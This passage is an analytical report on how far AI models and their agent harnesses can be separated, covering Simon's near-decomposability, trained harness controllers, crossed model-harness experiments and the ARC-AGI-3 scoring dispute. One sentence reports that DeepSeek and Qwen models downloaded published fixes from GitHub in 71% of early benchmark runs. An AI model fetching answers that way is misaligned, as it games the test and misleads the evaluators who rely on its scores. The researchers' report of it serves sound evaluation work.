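Bustamante would presumably accept the comparison but draw the opposite lesson, since he counts the wire format as part of the model. Much of this disagreement is over the word "format," which covers both a tendency in the weights to write calls in a certain way and the code that reads those calls. The tendency stays with the weights, but anyone with the specification can rewrite the code. The open-source harness gptme offers several tool formats as a setting. According to gptme's *Tool Formats*, models with heavy post-training on tagged calls often follow the tagged format better. When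 set to that format, gptme silently ignores calls the model writes in the older style.

The message format is an imperfect precedent for the harness. Serving software hides the format, so users never try to change it, while harness developers change their tools all the time. The format also determines only how a turn is written down, but a harness determines what information the model receives. The precedent is still good evidence against step 3 as a general principle, because fitting one thing to another does not by itself make them one system. It leaves open whether the ties between a model and its harness are unusually strong.

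### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between its rooms, and poor insulation between the cubicles within each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room will have a nearly uniform temperature after a few hours, but the rooms will still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building will have almost the same temperature.

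Simon writes the heat flow from cubicle i to cubicle j, per degree of difference, as a coefficient rᵢⱼ. It is large for neighbours in one room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that don't touch. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large coefficients form square blocks along the diagonal of the table, and everything outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Two results follow:

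- In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each room depends on the others only "in an aggregate way", so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

The choice of ε depends on how good an approximation we want, so a system may count as separable for one purpose or time span and not for another. The example also supports the point about history, because the rooms influenced each other until they reached the same temperature, yet the walls are still there.

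How much one part's behaviour changes when someone alters the other is a better measure of how separate a model and its harness are than how much passes between them. During a single run, the weights stay fixed, the harness code usually does too, and the two exchange little except text. That text can still have a strong effect, since one wrong field name is enough to block an edit.

Simon's phrase "in an aggregate way" makes this more precise. A model depends on its harness in an aggregate way if, for example, it needs only some tool that can edit files and can follow whatever instructions the prompt gives for using it. Harnesses should then be easy to swap. A model that works only with one set of parameter names depends on the details of its harness.

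In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the score of a model trained with one-line tool descriptions collapsed when the tools were merged, while a model trained with long explanations kept most of its score. Claude's trouble in Pi falls between these cases, because Claude got the diagnosis and the replacement text right and only formatted the call incorrectly.

Separability also has a practical benefit, which Simon illustrates with a safe. A lock with ten dials of a hundred settings takes about 50 billion billion tries to open by chance. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the lock takes about 500 tries, because each dial can be solved alone. Likewise, if models and harnesses were fully separable, a tester with ten of each could run every model in one harness and every harness with one model, which is 19 pairings, and predict the rest. If models and harnesses interacted strongly, the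 tester would have to run all 100.

A cheap measure would be useful here, and onusoz suggests one. Run a benchmark in the vendor's native harness, giving a score N, and in an agreed standard harness, giving S. Then

SHS = (N − S) / (N + S)

where SHS stands for "standard harness sensitivity". It is 0 when the model does equally well in both, 1 when it fails completely outside its native harness, and −1 when it fails completely inside it. A model that scores 60 and 40 gets 0.2.

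The number is easy to misread, though, because a native harness might just be better software that would lift any model from 40 to 60. A tester therefore needs at least a second model for comparison. There is also no agreed standard harness yet, as onusoz concedes. Estimates of fit depend on which other models are tested, too. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the estimate for one model-harness pair fell by more than half when the testers left one other model out of the comparison.

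### Hard cases

Some parts are hard to classify as scaffolding or training. The table sorts six of them by whether the weights change, whether someone can swap the part, and who controls it.

| Part | Do the main model's weights change? | Can someone swap it? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Not when someone edits it, though training may have fitted them to an earlier version | Yes, by editing text | Whoever runs the harness |
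| A tool's format | Not when someone edits it, though the model may have practised one format in training | Yes, perhaps at the cost of more failed calls | The harness's author, while the model's developer chooses which formats to train |
| Server-side compaction | Not during a run, though the developer may have trained the model for it | In part: an outside harness can write its own summary but cannot read the developer's encrypted one | The model's developer |
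| Private reasoning that only the developer can store | No | Hardly: an outside harness cannot rewrite it or pass it to another company's model | The model's developer |
| Trained harness controller | No, only the controller's own weights | Yes, and it can work with models it did not train with | Whoever trains or runs it |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Yes, it adds weights to the model | Yes, but it fits only the model it was made for | Whoever can load weights into the model |

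People often draw the line between code and learned behaviour. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) defines the boundary as the points where unpredictable model output passes into deterministic code. That works for a system prompt or an ordinary tool, but not for a controller that is itself a trained model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *HarnessBridge*, built one. (They are a different group from the team behind *MedicalHarness*.) HarnessBridge is a small language model that sits between a frozen main model and the computer. At each step it does two jobs, which in the notation of the agent loop amount to a learned version of C and a learned filter in front of U:

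- It takes the raw history and marks each piece to pass, compress or drop. It also puts a short list of unresolved errors, open constraints and current goals at the top.
- It takes the action proposed by the main model and lets it through or rejects it. A rejection must name the problem, cite evidence from the run and suggest an alternative. If it can't cite evidence, the action goes through.

To train HarnessBridge, the team prompted other models to do these jobs, then fine-tuned it on examples from successful runs that a judging model had approved. The full history is saved, so a bad summary can't destroy information.

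HarnessBridge mainly reduces token use, with little change in the number of tasks solved. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as the main model, it solved 33.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 30.3% for Terminus 2, and used about half as many tokens. On SWE-bench Verified it did slightly worse, solving 60.2% compared with 61.6%. It was also tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with larger models it had not trained with. GPT-5.4 solved 53.9% with either harness, but HarnessBridge cut its average input from 9.41 million tokens to 0.99 million. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 64.0% to 65.2%, a difference of one task in 89.

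HarnessBridge's ability to transfer to other models matters more here than its scores. It is trained and has its own weights, yet it does the work of a harness and can be attached to someone else's model. Training therefore no longer distinguishes a model from its harness, though the main model is still distinct from the system around it.

A fine-tuned adapter is the reverse case. It is a small, detachable set of extra weights, but it changes the function from context to output, so the combination is strictly a different model. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, describes adapters for particular harnesses. In the Pi harness, the unmodified Qwen model solved 38 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 25 with one adapter and 36 with another. Each figure comes from one run, so the gap between 38 and 36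 means little, but the fall to 25 is large enough to suggest that fitting weights to a harness can make performance much worse.

Compaction on the developer's servers and stored private reasoning also complicate the line between scaffolding and training. Both belong to C, since they determine what the model sees next, and neither alters the weights. An engineer at the company could presumably replace either one, but an outsider could not do so on equal terms. The parts are therefore separate as engineering, but the company's control over access joins them in practice.

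### Do models absorb the harness?

Even a clear line between scaffolding and training might move. McAteer (2026) argues in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, an essay for the newsletter Latent Space, that models keep taking over the work of the harness. In the cycle he describes, "train -> absorb -> shed -> repeat", a developer trains the model inside the harness, the model learns to do something the harness used to do, and engineers delete that part of the harness.

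The history of agents partly supports this. In October 2022, ReAct, in which a model alternates reasoning with actions, was only a prompting technique. By late 2024, OpenAI had trained a model, o1, to reason. McAteer also cites OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, and a statement by Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, that his team had deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt.

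The compaction example is better evidence because it is a developer's own account of a harness function entering the training. The deleted prompt is harder to interpret, since a harness can lose most of its prompt and keep most of its function. Claude may have learned the instructions, it may never have needed them, or Anthropic may have moved them. Barbaste and colleagues compared the same eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and found that rules for the agent's behaviour were moving from prompt text into configuration settings. They also cite a test of a harness's components in which tools, middleware (code that runs between the steps of the loop) and long-term memory accounted for the improvement, while the system prompt alone did not.

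People disagree about how much of the harness models can absorb. In *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, leehanchung (2026) predicts that almost all harness code, including retry rules, compaction strategies and lists of permitted tools, will "dissolve into the next generation of models". McAteer makes an exception for permissions because he thinks they would stop being permissions if a model absorbed them.

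McAteer has the better argument here. A permission check is valuable because it works whatever the model outputs, and making the model more reliable doesn't provide that.

*The Answer to the Harness Question* (Miessler, 2026) draws a different line, between what the user wants and how to get it done. Instructions on how to do the work are good candidates for training into the model because they are much the same for everyone. A particular company's goals and preferences are not in the training data, so something outside the weights has to supply them for each task.

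Absorption is awkward for the collapse argument, because saying that planning has moved from the harness into the model assumes a line between the two. A model also keeps the skills in its weights when it moves to another harness, so absorbing *general* skills should make it less dependent on its native one. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) takes this to its limit by using a harness to produce training material for a model that then runs without the harness.

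Keeping the model and harness strictly apart is also awkward because the division of labour between them changes from one release to the next, so a harness that suits one model can hold back its successor. Vaughan, citing Bustamante, gives the example of code that reset the context for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and became unnecessary overhead with Opus 4.6. A neutral harness may therefore not stay neutral. For example, a harness that supplies a plan at every step helps a model that cannot plan but may hinder one that can.

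Models can absorb a product's quirks as easily as general skills, which brings the dependence back. Breunig (2026) worries about this in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness*, because developers build the behaviour of their own harnesses into the weights and OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning service that customers could have used to train some of it away. Breunig expects such models to resemble "appliances, not general platforms", more reliable for many buyers but harder to use elsewhere.

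## How much of an agent's performance depends on the pairing?

In 2026, many research groups measured how much an agent's results change when its model moves to another harness. Some found a change no larger than the difference between two runs of the same agent, while others found gaps of more than 70 points.

### The crossed experiment

The standard design is a crossed experiment, in which testers run every model in every harness on the same tasks, ideally several times. The results fill a table with one cell per pairing. From that table, testers can work out how much of a score to credit to the model, the harness, the pairing and chance. Wang and colleagues, who ran such an experiment on medical tasks, write the score of model m in harness h on run σ as

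y(m, h, σ) = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and the harness effect βₕ is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is the pairing's average minus the average we would predict by adding μ, αₘ and βₕ. The last term, ε, is a single run's score minus its pairing's average.

Take an invented case with two models and two harnesses:

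| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 58 | 68 | 63 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Both harnesses average 64, so both harness effects are zero. Model A averages 2 points more than model B, so A's effect is +1 and B's is −1. Without an interaction, A would score 64 + 1 + 0 = 65 in both harnesses. It scores 70 and 60, so the interaction is +5 in harness 1 and −5 in harness 2. For B, it is the reverse, −5 in harness 1 and +5 in harness 2.

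To get each effect's share of the variation, we square the effects and add up the squares over the four cells. The models contribute 4 × 1² = 4, the harnesses 0 and the interaction 4 × 5² = 100, so the interaction accounts for 96% of the variation. Testing only in harness 1 would show A ahead by 12 points, while testing only in harness 2 would show B ahead by 8.

An interaction can also appear when the same harness is best for both models. Suppose B had scored 68 in harness 1 and 48 in harness 2. Harness 1 would then be better for both models, but the interaction would still be 2.5 points per cell, because B loses more than A in the worse harness. That would show that B depends more than A on a good harness. Supporting the claim that a model and its harness form one system requires a table like the first, in which the best harness changes with the model.

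People also often compare how much scores change when someone swaps the harness with how much they change when someone swaps the model, but this doesn't show how large the interaction is. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction adds equally to the spread across harnesses and the spread across models. In the invented table, swapping the harness changes each model's score by 10 points even though neither harness is better on average. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison from the public SWE-bench Verified ranking. The best and worst harnesses for one model were 19.4 points apart, and the Claude models in one harness spanned 22.8 points.

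Chance can also produce a table like the invented one. If each cell came from one run of 100 tasks, each score would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. The estimated interaction of 5 points would have a standard error of about 2.4, so it would only just be distinguishable from zero, and with 45 tasks per cell it would not be. Using the same tasks in every cell reduces the interaction's standard error, because a hard task tends to lower all four scores together.

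### How large the interaction is

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. The 107 tasks involved doing clinical calculations, searching long patient histories, processing clinical data and working on hospital websites. Every pairing attempted every task three times, for 8,025 attempts in all. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and run-to-run noise for 18%.

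About half of that interaction share is probably noise too. Each pairing's average comes from only three runs, so chance differences between the averages get counted as interaction. With 25 pairings, there are 16 independent comparisons for the interaction and 50 for the noise, so a noise share of 18% should add 18 × 16/50 ≈ 6 points to the interaction share. That leaves about 6% for a real fit between particular models and harnesses.

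The shares also depended heavily on the task. In searches through patient histories, the harness accounted for 25% of the variation, or 40% with the interaction included. In clinical data processing, where agents rarely succeeded, noise accounted for 40%, more than the model. Wang and colleagues compared the best harness with the runner-up for each model on each kind of task, 20 comparisons in all, and only two of the leads were clearly above zero. Both were for Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On the hospital websites, that model solved 26% of the tasks in Claude Code and none in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

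The choice of models can change the shares a great deal. In the general test of *Harness-Bench*, ten models each attempted 274 office and software tasks once in each of seven harnesses. Applying the same split to the published mean scores gives about 51% for the model, 11% for the harness and 38% for the interaction, which here includes noise because there was only one run. Most of the 38% comes from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in the open-source harness OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot, both also open source. Without Qwen, the interaction share falls to about 17%.

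Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, report one of the lowest figures. They ran models through Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models attempted a set of 445 tasks. The same split gives about 94% for the model, 2% for the harness, and 4% for the interaction and noise together. A large share for the model was expected because the four models differed widely, solving between about 69% and 94% of the tasks.

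Points are easier to compare between studies than shares, because shares depend so much on how different the models are. In Liu and Han's larger test, a typical pairing scored about 2 points above or below what the averages predict. The figure is also about 2 in *Harness-Bench* without Qwen, and it is 5 in the invented table.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger interactions. They crossed four harnesses with four models on up to six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task. On 45 bug-fixing tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 36.1% in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode. MiniMax M3, from another Chinese developer, solved 30.6% in Codex and 62.8% in OpenCode. DeepSeek's model scored 5.5 points higher than MiniMax's in Codex but 30.6 points lower in OpenCode. For these four cells alone, the interaction is about 9 points per cell, nearly twice that in the invented table.

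But MiniMax did best in a different harness at planning over long contexts. On LOCA-Bench, which tests this, it solved 87.0% of tasks in Codex, 21.0% in OpenCode and 12.7% in Pi. Codex was the best of the four harnesses there for every model, although it was the one in which MiniMax did worst at fixing bugs. The fit between a model and a harness therefore depended on the kind of task too.

To summarise how well a harness serves different models, Zhang and colleagues define Cross-Model Fit in three steps:

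1. For each model and benchmark, average the harness's task scores, counting a run as zero unless it ended normally and left a result that the grader could read.
2. Divide by the best such average that any of the four harnesses achieved with that model on that benchmark, then average over benchmarks. A model-specific Fit of 80 means that the harness reached 80% of the best observed score.
3. Take the geometric mean over the models, which penalises a harness that serves one of them badly.

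OpenCode came first with 87.5, followed by Pi with 77.1, Codex with 73.6 and LangChain's DeepAgents with 64.2. The middle ranks were uncertain, and leaving out one model put Codex above Pi. Codex was the best harness for the Qwen model, with a Fit of 91.2, but scored only 60.5 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether knowing the model helps in choosing a harness. For each of three models, they picked the harness that did best with the other two. This always gave OpenCode, which was the best choice for two of the models and 2.7 Fit points short of the best for the third. In a similar test in *Harness-Bench*, choosing a separate harness for each model, using one set of tasks, raised the share of new tasks fully completed by about 2.5 points over using a single harness for all models, but barely changed the mean score. Individual pairings can perform badly, but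 a harness that works well with several models is usually a good choice for another.

### Do models do best in their developer's harness?

If training fits a model to its native harness, the interaction between model and harness should favour native pairings. Arjmandi (2026) tested this in *Harness or Model?* by running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their developers' own harnesses (Anthropic's claude-agent-sdk and OpenAI's Codex, respectively) and in deepagents, the LangChain harness, which works with models from many companies. The tasks came from private company code and from programming contests held after the models' training ended, so neither model should have seen the answers.

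On 80 tasks with two runs each, Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in its native harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% and 54.4%. The difference between native and neutral was −1.25 points for Opus (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and +1.25 points for GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to +6.9). Both intervals include a 5-point advantage for the native harness, so this is weak evidence that native harnesses make no difference.

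The Opus average of −1.25 points also combines two opposite results. The native harness trailed by 9.0 points on the 61 tasks from company code but led by 23.7 on the 19 contest problems. When Arjmandi shuffled the task labels at random, a contrast this large appeared about 3 times in 1,000. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and the interval for the contest problems runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, since it solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

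Two features of the design limit how far these results generalize. Arjmandi first ran both native agents on 256 tasks and kept all 24 on which they disagreed, so such tasks made up 30% of the final set but only 9% of the original one. Each run was also limited to 20 minutes. With Opus, the neutral harness hit the limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one for the native harness, and 11 of those 32 had already produced a working fix. A longer limit might have favoured the neutral harness but also made it more expensive, since it already made about twice as many tool calls.

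Other tests also found little advantage for native harnesses. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code on the larger task set, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, it solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 in DeepSeek's own command-line harness, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three.

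The three GPT-5.6 models in *Harness-Bench* scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 points lower in Codex than their averages across the other six harnesses. On a much smaller set of 26 tasks involving images and other media, Codex was the best harness for two of the three models.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Code, each model's native harness and OpenCode on long AI research tasks. A model's best score out of three runs never differed by more than 0.035 between harnesses, and Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order in every harness. Average scores varied more. Kimi's average was 0.055 higher in its native harness than in Claude Code, but it was also 0.046 higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code, so little of the gain was specific to the native harness.

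*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, provides evidence on the other side. Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% of its tasks on the first attempt in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, its lowest score across four harnesses. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 78.5% in Claude Code and 78.1% in Codex. Opus led GLM by 14 points in Claude Code and trailed it by 8 in Codex. This is a large effect in the direction the one-system view predicts.

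*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to build and improve other AI agents, also reports higher scores in native harnesses than in a neutral one for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The three models had no failed builds in the neutral harness, so failed builds don't explain the gap. But there were only seven tasks, and Opus 5 did better in the neutral harness when the improvement stage was turned off. With Opus 4.8, Claude Code also used about three times as many tokens as the neutral harness, so some of the advantage may have come from doing more work.

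Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 49.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent. Both scores come from an uncontrolled public ranking, and Codex may be the better harness for any model.

### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

The finance-software company Ramp ran coding agents in their native harnesses and in a generic one that gave the model only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reanalysed the results, comparing each model's loss in the generic harness with its score on a general intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table gives the index scores of the models with the three largest and three smallest losses out of 13.

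| Model | Intelligence index | Native harness | Command line only | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Across all 13 models, smarter models tended to lose less (p = 0.051), and the index explained about 30% of the variation in how much they lost. micjm concludes that smart models probably don't need their own harness, but the evidence is weak. Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8, even though they have nearly the same index. Both OpenAI models in the table lost almost 10 points and both Anthropic models lost almost nothing, so the loss could depend on how each company trains its models or on how much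 its harness adds.

*Harness-Bench*, a larger comparison, similarly found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses. The rank correlation between average score and spread was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. However, the correlation depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average and a small spread in mean score, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9.1 points across harnesses.

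Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested seven harnesses on 350 bug-fixing tasks. GLM 5.1 solved 62.9% of the tasks in GenericAgent and 73.1% in Hermes Agent, a gap of about 10 points. The weaker Qwen 3.6-flash solved 38.5% and 62.8% in the same two harnesses, a gap of 24. Five harnesses ranked in the same order with both models, from best to worst: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw, nanobot and GenericAgent. With GLM, the other two ranked between Hermes Agent and GenericAgent. The weaker model lost more in worse harnesses, but the same harness was best for both, so this interaction doesn't support the one-system view.

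Hu and colleagues explain why a model's strength might matter differently from task to task. They compared two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and the more complex OpenCode, using ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. When the task was to repair a reported bug, the complex harness mainly made up for weaknesses in the model, so its benefit shrank as models improved. On more open-ended work, such as writing a whole code repository, only the stronger models could use its extra features, so its benefit grew as models improved. Of the components they built themselves, structured file tools and helper agents designed for the task helped most. General-purpose helper agents and context compression sometimes lowered the score.

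*PolyWorkBench* contradicts the simple claim that stronger models depend less on their harness. Opus 4.8 was the most sensitive of the models it describes, with a range of 22.5 points, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than a point across four harnesses. Strong models also look insensitive on easy tests. Opus 5.5 solved more than 93% of Liu and Han's larger task set in every harness, which left little room for any harness to improve its score.

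Overall, weaker models seem to lose more performance with a poor harness, mostly because they are more likely to break down completely. The evidence that strong models are insensitive to the harness comes mainly from bug fixing, where a bare command line is often enough.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference in outcomes between harnesses is noise. Liu and Han compared every harness swap with a rerun of the same agent. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did a typical harness swap. Swapping the model changed 26%. Each harness's advantage on particular tasks was also mostly unstable. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on a task in both of two runs. The same harness won both times in 5 of those cases, and the winner changed in the other 7.

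At that level of noise, testers would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time on 45 tasks. On 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Even on 445 tasks, a single run can be misleading. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that disappeared when Liu and Han combined the two runs.

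Some reported harness effects come from how testers connected the harness to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues first ran OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 through a bare connection to the tests, and it solved 19.3% of tasks. In 69.1% of cases, the grader couldn't apply the submitted change to the code. With a full connection, which collected the changes directly from the edited files, the same model and harness solved 71.2%. That 52-point gap is larger than almost any difference between harnesses in these studies, and it had nothing to do with how well the model fitted the harness.

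Smaller settings can have similar effects. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of bug fixes, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses, one of the clearest gaps in Liu and Han's data. They link the gap to the limit on the length of a single response. When a response was cut off, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 of its attempts ended that way. Raising the limit and rerunning the affected tasks increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the gain was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so an evaluation could rank OpenCode differently depending on the model used.

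The studies also define performance differently. In Wang and colleagues' calculation and patient-history tasks, harnesses differed mostly in how often a run ended with an answer, by up to 54 points for the same model. On questions that every harness had answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten comparisons. Measured harness effects will therefore be larger in studies that count a missing answer as a failure than in studies that use tasks on which every harness finishes.

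Wang and colleagues then built a simple harness in which they could switch off one component at a time. Removing the planning tool cut GPT-OSS-120B's median run on the hospital websites from 176.5 steps to 63 and its success rate by 18 points. The same change made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B there. When the harness hid its tools behind a search function, Qwen found the right tool but called it by name instead of using the separate calling command the harness expected. This happened in 95 of 96 runs of the calculation tasks and tripled token use without changing the score.

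The remaining disagreement comes from the choice of harnesses and tasks. A mature native harness may beat a bare command line by a wide margin but another mature harness by very little. Even a bare command line often does well on bug fixing, which is probably why Liu and Han's results vary so little across harnesses. Gaps are larger on longer, less familiar tasks, such as those in LOCA-Bench and PolyWorkBench. Internet access can also distort results. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network.

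### What size of interaction would support the one-system view

The invented table gives a way to set a threshold. Suppose A and B come from different developers, harness 1 is native to A and harness 2 is native to B. The average native advantage is then

(A in 1 + B in 2 − A in 2 − B in 1) / 2 = (70 + 68 − 60 − 58) / 2 = 10

This is twice the interaction per cell. The overall differences between the models and between the harnesses cancel, because each model and each harness appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the advantage of running a model in its own harness remains. The ranking of the two models flips between harnesses whenever this advantage is larger than the average gap between the models, which is 2 points here.

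A native advantage of about 10 points would be a reasonable threshold for the one-system view, if it persisted across reruns and appeared for several developers' models on several kinds of task. Liu and Han cite a study finding that ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by 6 points, well below that threshold. A 10-point advantage would also reorder any two models whose averages are less than 10 points apart, so a score for the model alone would often be misleading. An advantage of 2 or 3 points would matter only when comparing models with similar scores, though the leading models are often that close.

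Most comparisons between mature harnesses show differences well under 10 points. In the bug-fixing tests with reruns or intervals, native harnesses led by about 2 points or less. *PolyWorkBench*'s 22.5-point range for Opus 4.8 is far above the 10-point threshold. Ramp's losses were nearly 10 points, but that comparison was with a bare command line. Models and their harnesses are therefore nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, though some pairings fit much better or worse than the rest.

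Many of the worst pairings also perform badly for reasons that engineers can fix without changing the model's weights, such as a response limit or an awkward way of calling tools. A performance loss that remained after they had repaired the harness would be stronger evidence for treating the model and harness as one trained system.

Even a large native advantage would not by itself show that training caused it. To test that, testers need to move the same model between harnesses before and after training it in one of them. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan that comes close to this. It reports that models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the base models varied far less. A loss that large in a frontier model, compared with its own earlier checkpoint, would be strong evidence that training had made the model depend on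 its harness.

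## Which ARC-AGI-3 score is the model's?

Most swaps between mature harnesses change a score by well under 10 points. But on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games, a swap raised the best score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9%. This result bears on the one-system view because OpenAI, in a dispute over an earlier model, had defended the more generous harness partly by arguing that it matches how the company trains its models.

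### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure how efficiently AI systems learn something new. Its games appear on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, and the player can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each game has several levels, and that the later ones build on rules the player should have learned earlier. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it before the foundation would consider using it.

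The score depends on how many moves the agent makes. If a typical human tester needs h moves to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap of 1.15. Here h is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. An agent that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. An agent that matches the human pace on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. Only moves count, so thinking is free. But an agent that forgets a rule has to spend moves finding it again, often in the late levels that matter most.

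The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games for official tests of commercial models, and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition.

At launch, the foundation said its official leaderboard would not use a harness. The tests did use one by this report's definition, because a short program sent the model the current board, carried out the move in its reply and kept that reply for the next turn. The foundation ruled out tools and strategies because, it said, a score earned with a harness full of advice about these games measures the intelligence of the harness's designers.

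Early tests supported this. Researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then ran them on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation concluded that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The result also showed that the model could solve some games it failed completely under official conditions.

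The official harness also changed. In a post quoted in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation introduced a new prompt that explicitly invited the model to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Those models had all scored 0.5% or less, as far as published figures show, and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16%.

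### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games that month. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had already finished Pokémon FireRed, so the company looked at how it had played the benchmark's games. OpenAI published the results on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. With *retained reasoning*, the private reasoning stays in the context from one move to the next.

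The other problem was that the official harness deleted the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the context held at most about 42 boards, and a long game can take more moves than that. *Compaction* summarizes older messages instead, so early discoveries can survive.

Both settings change only the context, not the games or the permitted moves. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. With both settings on, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

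OpenAI gives two reasons for preferring its own settings. The first is that they match how people use the models, since ChatGPT and Codex both retain reasoning and compact long conversations. That is a good reason to report the higher score to someone choosing a model for real work. The second is that OpenAI trains its models with these settings. That may be true, but the experiment can't show that training caused the gap. OpenAI turned on both settings for one model and published a score only for the combination. A model never trained with retained reasoning might also do badly if it had to rediscover the game on every move.

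François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would exclude a harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but allow a general setting that every API customer can switch on. Models from different companies may then run under different conditions, which he called "a potential parity issue". He thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

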